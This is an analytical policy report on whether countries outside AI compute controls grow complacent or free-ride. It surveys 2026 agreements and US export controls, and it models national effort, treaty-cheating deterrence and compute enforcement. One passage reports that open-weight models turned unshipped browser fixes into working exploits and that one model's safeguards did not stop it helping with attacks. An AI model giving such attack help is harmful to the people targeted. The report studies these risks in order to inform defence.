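# Complacency and free-riding by countries outside international limits on AI compute

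## Compute controls as they stand, and who is outside them

International limits on AI compute could undo part of their own effect if countries outside them become complacent or free-ride. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. When some states restrict those chips and data centres, the rest may conclude that others are already controlling the spread of dangerous AI, and do less about it themselves. A state is complacent if it does less because it underestimates the remaining risk. It free-rides if it judges the risk correctly but leaves others to reduce it, since it will benefit anyway. A state may also do less because the controls have worked and less risk remains. That reduction is warranted, though observers can mistake it for complacency.

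As of December 2026 there appears to be no international agreement that caps AI compute, so nobody has yet been able to observe directly how countries outside one behave. The existing international dialogues and declarations, of which there are a handful, do not limit compute. National export controls, chiefly American, restrict who may buy the best chips. Evidence on how outsiders behave therefore has to come indirectly, from those export controls or from comparable regimes in other fields.

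### Why governments reach for compute

Building one of the most capable AI systems takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone with access can copy data and algorithms in minutes, and people can change employers or countries. Compute is harder to move unnoticed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", with a concentrated supply chain, a description it takes from a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and others.

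Compute is excludable because only a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats the Dutch company ASML as the bottleneck in supplying them. A government with authority over any of these firms can hold up supply to everyone further down the chain. Compute is detectable because a data centre for the largest training runs holds many thousands of chips and draws as much electricity as a town. Satellites can photograph it, and the local grid operator has to know about it. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and developers can add up the arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model.

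Some laws already use that last property. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The threshold triggers oversight but doesn't limit how much compute the developer can use. Researchers have proposed treaties that would go further, but none has been adopted.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. The link between more training compute and better models is only an empirical regularity, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scholefield and colleagues cite one recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months for this reason. A control that stays the same covers less of the risk each year, so a government outside it has poor grounds for treating its existence as a sign that anyone is safe.

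### Parties, outsiders and third countries

A party is a state that has accepted an agreement's obligations. A non-party, or outsider, is a state that has not. "Third country" is an export control term for a state that neither imposes a given set of controls nor is targeted by them, and it can be either a party or a non-party. When the United States restricts chip sales to China, Japan is a third country, regardless of how many declarations it has signed with the United States.

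Proliferation here means the spread of dangerous AI capability to more actors. It can happen through chips, rented compute, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which fit in a file) or know-how. Leakage occurs when restricted activity moves to a place outside the controls instead of stopping. For instance, a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad, which is known as remote access. Leakage is a persistent problem for partial controls, which cover only some of the states able to host or pass on large amounts of compute. Every control now in force is partial. The amount of leakage depends in good part on the effort of states with no obligations under the controls, where effort means whatever a state spends or does to slow proliferation or to protect itself from the results.

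### The United States and China

American officials now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write artificial intelligence. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* traces the usage to an executive order by President Trump. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a newcomer could easily mistake an agreement on SI, which is an agreement on AI, for something narrower and more alarming.

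The new term "super intelligence" matters because the main bilateral arrangement uses it. In late September 2026, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which the two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange of views is due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

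Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave somewhat more detail in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert for serious incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited Reuters reporting in mid-November that the alert mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

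Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described the summit as ending without a major breakthrough.

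In these accounts, neither government commits to slowing AI development or limiting compute. Bessent was explicit that the race continues. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. A third government that took the dialogue as a sign that the two leading AI powers were jointly managing the problem would be assuming much more than these accounts support.

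### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips to energy. It began with a declaration in Washington in December 2025. Accounts of the founders differ. VOA lists Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as signing with the United States, while the Elcano Royal Institute also counts the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom as founding members. The European Union joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). After that month's summit, the group had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean thinks well of the initiative but reports the standard criticisms, including that it is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

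On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is mostly shared principles. The signatories define the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" on which AI supply chains depend, call their protection a shared endeavour, and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including one on security and resilience.

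The declaration does not commit its signatories to stopping the theft or smuggling of AI technologies, although VOA reported that they would work together to do so. It mentions theft and "illicit transfer" only in its definition of a sensitive technology, and it does not mention smuggling. The nearest thing to an enforcement commitment is a line reaffirming the importance of cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own rules. The Chinese outlet Guancha likewise concluded, in 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), that there is no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding system of joint export limits on China.

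In a sentence that bears directly on free-riding, the declaration's signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They evidently see that each of them gains from the others' checks, which is what makes free-riding attractive. But no signatory has promised any particular amount of vigilance, so one that let its own checks lapse would not break any stated duty.

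### The Paris Declaration and the Shanghai organisation

Two further groupings have formed around AI, with different leaders and purposes. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They commit to a common framework for evaluating models, to publishing non-sensitive results and to sharing information about incidents. The developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their own models, including during training. The declaration is more concrete on safety than the San Francisco text, but it sets no ceiling on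 compute, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

China's own project is the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China describes its aims as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Neither report mentions limits on chips or data centres.

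### American export controls

The only restrictions on AI compute today are the export rules of one country, the United States. Companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under a licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. The rules place duties on exporters and on companies that pass the chips on, but not on other governments. They still apply in third countries, because they cover chips that have left the United States, and a step the Commerce Department took on 16 November extends to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

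Officials in a third country may help to enforce these rules, ignore them or quietly profit from the trade around them. The rules do not oblige them to help Washington, so their conduct is the best available evidence of what outsiders do when someone else controls compute. The evidence is imperfect because US policy has commercial and military aims as well as safety ones. A government that does little to help may disagree with the policy, so its inaction does not necessarily show how it rates the danger from AI.

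American officials also acknowledge that China's ability to make its own chips limits what the controls can do. Trump said on 20 November that China makes chips too, and would make more if the United States stopped selling. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, and said Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still keep a good deal of compute from China, but a third country that expects this to last indefinitely is assuming that Chinese chipmakers won't catch up.

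### Outside which arrangement?

The table lists the members named in published accounts. The Pax Silica list dates from June 2026 and comes from The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). It is incomplete, since it has 20 countries and Bean counts 24.

| Arrangement | Named members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | United States, China | Stan |
| Pax Silica | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, UAE, UK, US | The National |
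| San Francisco Declaration | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK, US | Tulsa Today |
| Paris Declaration (governments) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, UK | Government.nl |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and others in Africa and Asia, 29 in all | AsiaOne |

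The San Francisco list may have grown since. Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the signing, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

Whether a country counts as an outsider depends on the arrangement. Brazil is a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, but it signed neither the San Francisco nor the Paris text and is not among the Pax Silica members that The National lists. American and Chinese officials might well disagree about whether it is an outsider. Canada signed in Paris and had guest status when Pax Silica began, but has not become a member. The United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica and signed in San Francisco, but it did not sign the Paris text and remains a third country under US export controls, which can apply to its data centres.

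The word "outsider" is therefore useful only if one specifies what a state is outside, and since when. Every state is outside a cap on compute, because none exists, and the outsiders to US export controls include close American allies. The distinction also affects how one should judge a state that relaxes its own efforts. The declarations of 2026 have so far created working groups and promises, so a government that cut its efforts because of them would struggle to defend this as a warranted reduction. A government that relaxed because export controls had kept chips away from a dangerous actor might have a better case.

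To tell whether outsiders do less because others act, one would need to know what officials in a particular country believe about the remaining risk, what the country does, and whether either changed because of the controls or for an unrelated reason such as an election, a budget cut or a new trade deal. The remedy depends on the reason. Better information might move a complacent government, but not one that understands the risk and prefers to let others reduce it. In that case, the coalition would have to change what the government gains or loses by contributing. If the controls have lowered the risk, the right response to a state that does less may be to leave it alone.

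## Why controls might lead outsiders to do less, or more

Complacency, free-riding and a warranted reduction in spending look the same in a government's budget. A simple model of the government's choice distinguishes them and also shows why some controls give outsiders a reason to spend more.

### How much effort makes sense

Consider a government outside the controls that is deciding how much effort, e, to make. Let p be the chance that a dangerous capability reaches someone who does harm with it, and H the harm in dollars. Each unit of effort costs c. Effort has diminishing returns: e units leave a fraction exp(−k·e) of the risk in place, where k measures how well effort works. The government wants the lowest total of expected harm and spending:

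p·H·exp(−k·e) + c·e

It should keep adding effort until a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevents. That happens when p·H·k·exp(−k·e) = c, and solving for e gives the best level:

e* = (1/k)·ln(p·H·k/c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If p·H·k is smaller than c, even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the government should do nothing.

These figures are invented and only illustrate the mechanism. Let H be $50bn, c be $0.1bn per unit, and k be 0.5, so that each unit of effort removes about 39% of the remaining risk. Before any controls, p is 0.20, and the formula gives 7.8 units of effort, or $782m of spending.

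If other countries impose controls that cut p to 0.10, the best level of spending falls to $644m, a warranted reduction of $138m. If officials wrongly believe that the controls have cut p to 0.02, they spend $322m, and the further reduction of $322m is complacency.

Free-riding arises because H includes only the $50bn of harm that would fall on the government's own country. Suppose the harm to all countries, its own included, is $200bn, and the government's effort protects all of them equally. A government that judges the risk correctly would spend $921m if it counted all of this harm. It spends $644m when it counts only the harm to its own country, so the free-riding gap is $277m.

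| Case (invented figures) | Spending | Expected harm left to the outsider | Expected harm left to all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, p = 0.20 | $782m | $200m | $800m |
| Controls, p = 0.10, judged correctly | $644m | $200m | $800m |
| Controls, p = 0.10, officials believe 0.02 | $322m | $1,000m | $4,000m |
| Controls, p = 0.10, everyone's harm counted | $921m | $50m | $200m |

The complacent government ends up worse off than if nobody had imposed controls. Its spending and remaining expected harm total $1,322m, compared with $982m before the controls, because it spends $460m less but faces $800m more expected harm.

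Even a warranted reduction in effort can cancel the safety gain from controls. Here the controls halved the risk, but the outsider cut its effort by just enough to leave the remaining harm unchanged, and took the whole benefit as a saving. The offset is complete only because of the particular formula used, and other assumptions would give a partial one. The effect on other countries depends on whom the effort protected. They lose nothing if the outsider stops hardening its own hospitals and power grid, but they do lose protection if it stops catching smugglers.

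In this model, by contrast, the controls do not affect the free-riding gap. With p at 0.20, a government that counted everyone's harm would spend about $1,060m, again $277m more than the government actually spends. Finding that an outsider contributes less than its share therefore does not show that the controls caused the shortfall.

Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to beliefs or selfishness. If officials make each unit of effort twice as effective, so that k rises from 0.5 to 1, the best level of spending at p = 0.10 falls from $644m to $391m, and the remaining harm halves. Some governments also have little to lose. With these figures, a country facing less than $2bn of harm should spend nothing at p = 0.10, however well informed its officials are.

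### When controls make effort more worthwhile

An outsider's effort often does little good unless other countries act too, unlike in the cases discussed so far. A customs service that stops smuggled chips at its own port achieves little if the smugglers can use a port in a neighboring country.

Let q be the chance that the other routes are closed. If they are open, the outsider's effort changes nothing. The government should therefore act as if the risk were p·q, the part it can affect, and the best level of effort becomes (1/k)·ln(p·q·H·k/c).

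Suppose that before the controls p and q are both 0.20, with q low because most other routes are open. Then p·q is 0.04, and the best level of spending is $461m. The controls halve p to 0.10 but close most of the other routes, which raises q to 0.80. This doubles p·q to 0.08 and raises the best level of spending to $599m. The government has good reason to spend $138m more even though the danger has halved, because its port is now one of the few routes still open.

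In general, spending should rise if the controls raise q by a larger factor than they reduce p. Controls that cover nearly every route could do that, but controls that leave out several large hosts of data centres probably couldn't, because each host could cite the others as a reason not to spend. Whether spending rises or falls may therefore depend on how many countries remain outside, and one more country joining could matter much more when few are left.

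Controls can also make officials more alarmed. A government that sees Washington and Beijing accept costly limits on their own industries may conclude that the danger is greater than it had assumed, and raise its estimate of p or H. Leakage could have the same effect if officials notice restricted activity moving into their country. Any of these effects could outweigh the pull towards complacency, and the model alone does not determine which does.

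### Whose effort counts

Protection from dangerous AI is partly a public good, meaning that a country benefits whether or not it contributes. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the smallest or largest contribution can determine the amount instead.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work that builders put into a single wall. If attackers can climb over the lowest section, it depends on the builder who contributes least. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the builder who contributes most.

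Varian then works out how much effort two self-interested agents would make, given each one's benefit from success and cost of effort. When success depends on total effort, the agent with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other does none. Adding more agents of the same kind doesn't increase the total. The result is the same when success depends on the strongest contributor. Under the weakest-link rule, each agent matches the other's effort up to the level that suits it, so the agent with the lower ratio determines how much both do. Several outcomes are then stable, including one in which neither does anything, because neither gains from making an effort alone.

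Free-riding should therefore be mildest where the weakest contributor determines the outcome and worst where the strongest does. Hirshleifer derived this ordering, and the laboratory results in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) agree with it.

Efforts against AI proliferation include all of these types. Intelligence about smuggling networks is close to a total-effort good, because each country's contribution adds to the whole. An effective test for dangerous capabilities, or a fix for a software flaw that AI systems exploit, is a best-shot good, because one success can serve everyone. Keeping restricted chips from a determined buyer is nearer to a weakest-link problem, because the buyer needs only one willing seller.

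Outsiders would therefore probably leave research and testing to others first, and relax their own border checks last. But they would relax border checks last only if they believed that other countries' borders were secure, which is the same condition that q represents in the effort model. When officials think q is low, a weakest-link problem gives them no more reason to act than any other problem, and everyone waiting could be a stable outcome.

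In an extension of Varian's model that adds an attacker, the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are low enough relative to what it stands to lose, compared with the same ratio for the attacker. The defender then keeps making just enough effort to deter attacks, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of the danger. To a newly appointed minister who saw the spending but no attacks, cutting the budget would seem sensible, but it would lead to attacks.

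### Controls buy time

Whether officials are complacent depends on what controls can do. Restricting chips slows developers who need to train a model. It does much less once someone has published a trained model's weights, because copying the file takes almost no compute and running the model takes far less than training it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting which AI systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urge governments to adapt as well, by reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, goes further, arguing that governments should concentrate on "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance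 at the frontier and its wide availability. On either view, an outside country that treats the controls as a substitute for preparing misunderstands their purpose.

A rough guide to the length of the buffer is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which users reach only through the developer's servers. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, as measured by its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

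In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at attacking computer systems, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's February model on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Anthropic's model from November 2025. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders and notes that a developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

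More recent results suggest a somewhat longer lag on cyber. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of findings on the subject. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber than the strongest closed American models. CAISI's joint tests with the British institute found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the leading American models at writing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

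These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a model can be far behind in ability but only months behind in time when the frontier moves quickly. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026, so the lag could lengthen. A government that planned for a lag of exactly four months would be assuming more precision than anyone has, but none of the measurements supports planning for a lag of many years.

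An outsider also has reason to worry before the very best models leak. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The same tests of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Chinese companies make GLM and Kimi, and China is the main target of American chip controls. The controls may have lengthened the lag, but they did not stop Chinese companies from releasing models that people in every third country can download.

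The difference between delay and prevention matters a great deal in the effort model. Suppose the government plans over five years, harm is equally likely at any point, and controls delay the dangerous capability by six months. The delay removes a tenth of the period of exposure, so p falls from 0.20 to about 0.18. The best level of spending falls from $782m to about $760m, a warranted reduction of roughly $20m instead of $138m. An official who hears that controls "work" and halves the estimated risk has mistaken delay for prevention. If anything, a government might want to spend the money sooner, so that preparation has time to take effect.

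### A shorter time to react

Even limits that hold may protect less as time passes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause the development of frontier AI while continuing research on safety. Capabilities stand still during the pause, but compute keeps growing because both countries go on building data centres. A country that secretly breaks the agreement two years into the pause therefore has far more compute than one that breaks it at the start, and needs less time to reach its rival's level.

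In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to absorb as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Compute doubles every six months and the speed of research at a given capability doubles every 12, so a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

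The agreement lasts only if each country would rather comply than cheat. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors uncover cheating at a rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − exp(−m·w). Deterring a cheat then requires

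m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w ≈ 0.383/w

But inspections cost money. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring at a rate of one finding a month would cost it 27, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when w, the follower's catch-up time, is 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than cooperation is worth.

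The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast, as Gan acknowledges. The payoffs are not based on evidence, the example assumes that a country can respond as soon as it learns of cheating, and the leader's own window for cheating stays fixed at 12 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if either a response takes two months to organise or compute doubles every three months instead of six. It lasts until month 25.5 if the agreement also commits both countries to the same verified safety research. Although the date varies, in every variation Gan tries that leaves a country any time to respond at the start, that time shrinks as the pause goes on.

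Both countries in the model are parties, so it does not predict what outsiders will do. But a non-party with enough chips should also see its catch-up time shrink, because that result requires only a frozen frontier and a country whose compute keeps growing. Each chip shipment that its neighbours let through adds to its compute and so shortens the catch-up time. In Gan's calculations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, a modest gain.

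The model also shows two ways an outsider could become complacent while following events closely. First, it might track the capability gap between the leader and everyone else. That gap stays the same during a compliant pause, so an official watching it would see nothing wrong while the time to respond halves. Second, it might take the agreement's survival as proof that inspections are strong. At the level of monitoring that just deters a follower, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. The agreement holds because cheating isn't quite worth the risk, and a rival with different payoffs might cheat.

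Agreements between the United States and China also do not bind everyone who could misuse AI. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, includes a reply by Zheng Lefeng, who calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient. He argues that because AI is cheap to copy and already in wide commercial use, malicious actors can move to whichever systems are least regulated, a practice he calls "security arbitrage". A third government that relaxed its rules because Washington and Beijing had tightened theirs would probably attract them.

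### Is doing less a sensible division of labour?

One could accept all of this and still defend an outsider that does little. The few countries that control the chip supply chain can restrict it without spending much. A country with no chip industry would have to spend heavily to achieve a fraction as much, and that money might save more lives if spent on hospitals. Varian's model supports this view. In its total-effort case, the best outcome for everyone is for the agent with the lowest cost to do all the work, so an outsider with higher costs should contribute nothing.

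Suppose, continuing the earlier example with invented figures, that a coalition can supply each unit of effort for $0.05bn, half the outsider's cost, and counts only the $150bn of harm that would fall on its own members. At p = 0.10 it spends $501m, leaving $133m of expected harm to all countries, and the outsider has no reason to add anything. If the outsider had done the whole job alone, counting the harm to everyone, it would have spent $921m and left $200m of expected harm. In this case the outsider's failure to contribute costs the world very little, and insisting on equal contributions would waste money.

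The argument fails when nobody else can replace the outsider's effort. In the earlier case, where p is 0.10 and other routes are closed with probability 0.80, expected harm to all countries is $4.8bn if the outsider spends $599m on its own route and $20bn if it does nothing. A coalition cannot reduce the $20bn by spending more on routes it has already closed. A data centre that rents computing power to anyone who pays is one example, since only the host government has ready legal authority over it. A small country can reasonably leave research into tests for dangerous capabilities to Britain or the United States, because they can do that work in its place.

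A division of labour also implies that the outsider does some of the work. A government that stops tracking chips and spends the money on defending its hospitals from cyberattacks has specialised, but one that cuts both is relying on others and would need to show that they are covering the risk. In Varian's model, even the country best placed to do the work tends to do too little, because it ignores the benefit to others. The shortfall was small in the example above because the coalition's members bore three quarters of the harm, but it would be much larger if they bore a tenth.

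There are also costs that an outsider imposes simply by staying out. The technical governance team at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and lists the burdens that non-parties would place on it:

- The coalition has to monitor even harmless non-parties, which is expensive and falls hardest on small members with little intelligence capacity of their own.
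- Parties can secretly move forbidden research to countries that nobody monitors, and the suspicion that others are doing so erodes trust.
- Researchers can emigrate. Few people are able to advance frontier AI, so even a handful would make a difference.
- A non-party may race for superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it, and parties that doubt they can stop it may then join the race.
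- Work on algorithms and hardware outside the agreement reduces the number of chips that a dangerous project needs.
- Companies with lower safety costs can undercut those in party states, which gives the latter a reason to lobby against joining.

MIRI is arguing for its own proposal and gives no figures for these burdens. Several of them also have little to do with complacency or free-riding. A country could spend heavily on its own protection and still attract emigrating researchers or undercut its neighbours on price, so persuading it to make more effort would not solve those problems. MIRI proposes to address them with inducements to join and penalties for staying outside. The monitoring burden is different, because an outsider could relieve much of it with little effort by reporting what chips it hosts and who uses them. An outsider that refuses to do this has a weak claim to be dividing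 the labour rather than free-riding.

Some governments may want to do more but be unable to. Qi Haotian, writing in the same set of essays as Chan, notes that many developing countries are highly exposed to AI-enabled crime and disinformation but lack the capacity to regulate or enforce. In the model, their c is high, so they make less effort at any given estimate of the risk. Telling their officials that the danger is greater than they think would help only a little, and criticizing them for free-riding wouldn't help at all.

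## Measuring what outsiders believe and what they do

There appears to be no index of what governments believe and do about AI proliferation. But specialists in nuclear non-proliferation have scored national trade controls for years, and much of their method also applies to AI.

### Choosing the countries

A country belongs on the list if it hosts a lot of compute, if chips pass through it on their way elsewhere, or if it could soon buy enough to matter.

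According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so countries other than the United States and China may hold the equivalent of around three million.

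An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters, from May 2025, put China's share at 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems. Any list built from public evidence will probably understate secretive countries' compute in the same way.

Chips may also be located in one country, owned by a company in another and used by customers in a third. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI warns that its ownership data do not show who uses the chips. For this purpose location matters most, because the host government has legal authority over the site. An analyst should still note where foreign customers rent a large amount of compute. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote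 access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

The US rule of November 2026 provides a first list of transit countries, naming Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as places with a higher risk of diversion to China. The list reflects what American officials had noticed by then, and smugglers who read it will look for other countries to ship through.

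Countries that could soon matter are harder to pick. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts in announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which is more than the 21 it projects for the whole of Europe by 2031. Many of these projects may never open. In a ranking of competitiveness by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster, and the Emirates would fall from the top two to fourth if a war delayed them by 18 months. Because the order could change this fast, an annual review of the list seems about right.

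### Why the list grows

The list also depends on how much compute a dangerous capability requires. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equivalent model about every eight months.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, for a training run of fixed length, and that this requirement halves every eight months. It would fall to 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. A country with 15,000 H100-equivalents could not produce the capability now but could in about 22 months, so it belongs on any list meant to last two years. If the halving time were 16 months, it would take the same country about 44 months. Eight months is an average across models, and nobody knows whether it holds for a particular dangerous capability, so it's worth drawing up the list at both rates.

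The number of sites grows too. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory study how enforcement weakens as the required compute shrinks. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100. These counts include data centres of every kind, many without AI chips, but they give an idea of how many more governments would have something to inspect.

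A country's largest cluster may also be the wrong thing to count, and its total compute is a safer criterion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that advances in distributed training will let several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each share a large training run. They also point out that export controls concentrate compute and so reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Better algorithms increase that number, so an analyst would have to keep updating the list of these governments to see which effect is larger.

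### What each government could do

An outside government can do five things about the spread of dangerous AI:

1. License imports and re-exports of advanced chips, and check where the chips go.
2. Register large data centres and check who their customers are.
3. Secure the facilities, and any valuable model weights in them, against theft.
4. Test models for dangerous capabilities and keep track of incidents.
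5. Defend its own people and infrastructure against AI-assisted cyber and biological attack.

Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy helps to show which of these a coalition would miss most. They divide the enforcement of a compute agreement into three problems. The first is preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored facility. The second is detecting hidden capacity, meaning chips that already exist outside monitoring. The third is preventing escape, their term for a monitored facility breaking the rules.

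Licensing chips addresses acquisition. Registering data centres helps reveal hidden capacity, and checking customers helps prevent escape. Physical security helps a little with both acquisition and escape, since it makes chips harder to steal. The taxonomy covers only hardware, so it excludes testing, defence and the theft of weights. A government could score well in all three categories without having done anything that Koopmanschap and Barten would count.

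A review of eight published proposals found that they put more weight on preventing escape (15 types of policy) than on preventing uncontrolled acquisition (11) or detecting hidden capacity (eight). These counts depend on how finely the policies are divided, and the neglect is uneven, since seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. But policies that matter for outsiders are often missing. Only two proposals include detecting illegal chip trade, two require compute providers to check their customers, and one restricts non-parties' access to cloud computing.

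Hidden capacity is a bigger problem with outsiders than with parties. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, most existing chips come under monitoring because states declare them when they join. Outsiders make no such declaration, so the coalition has to find their chips some other way.

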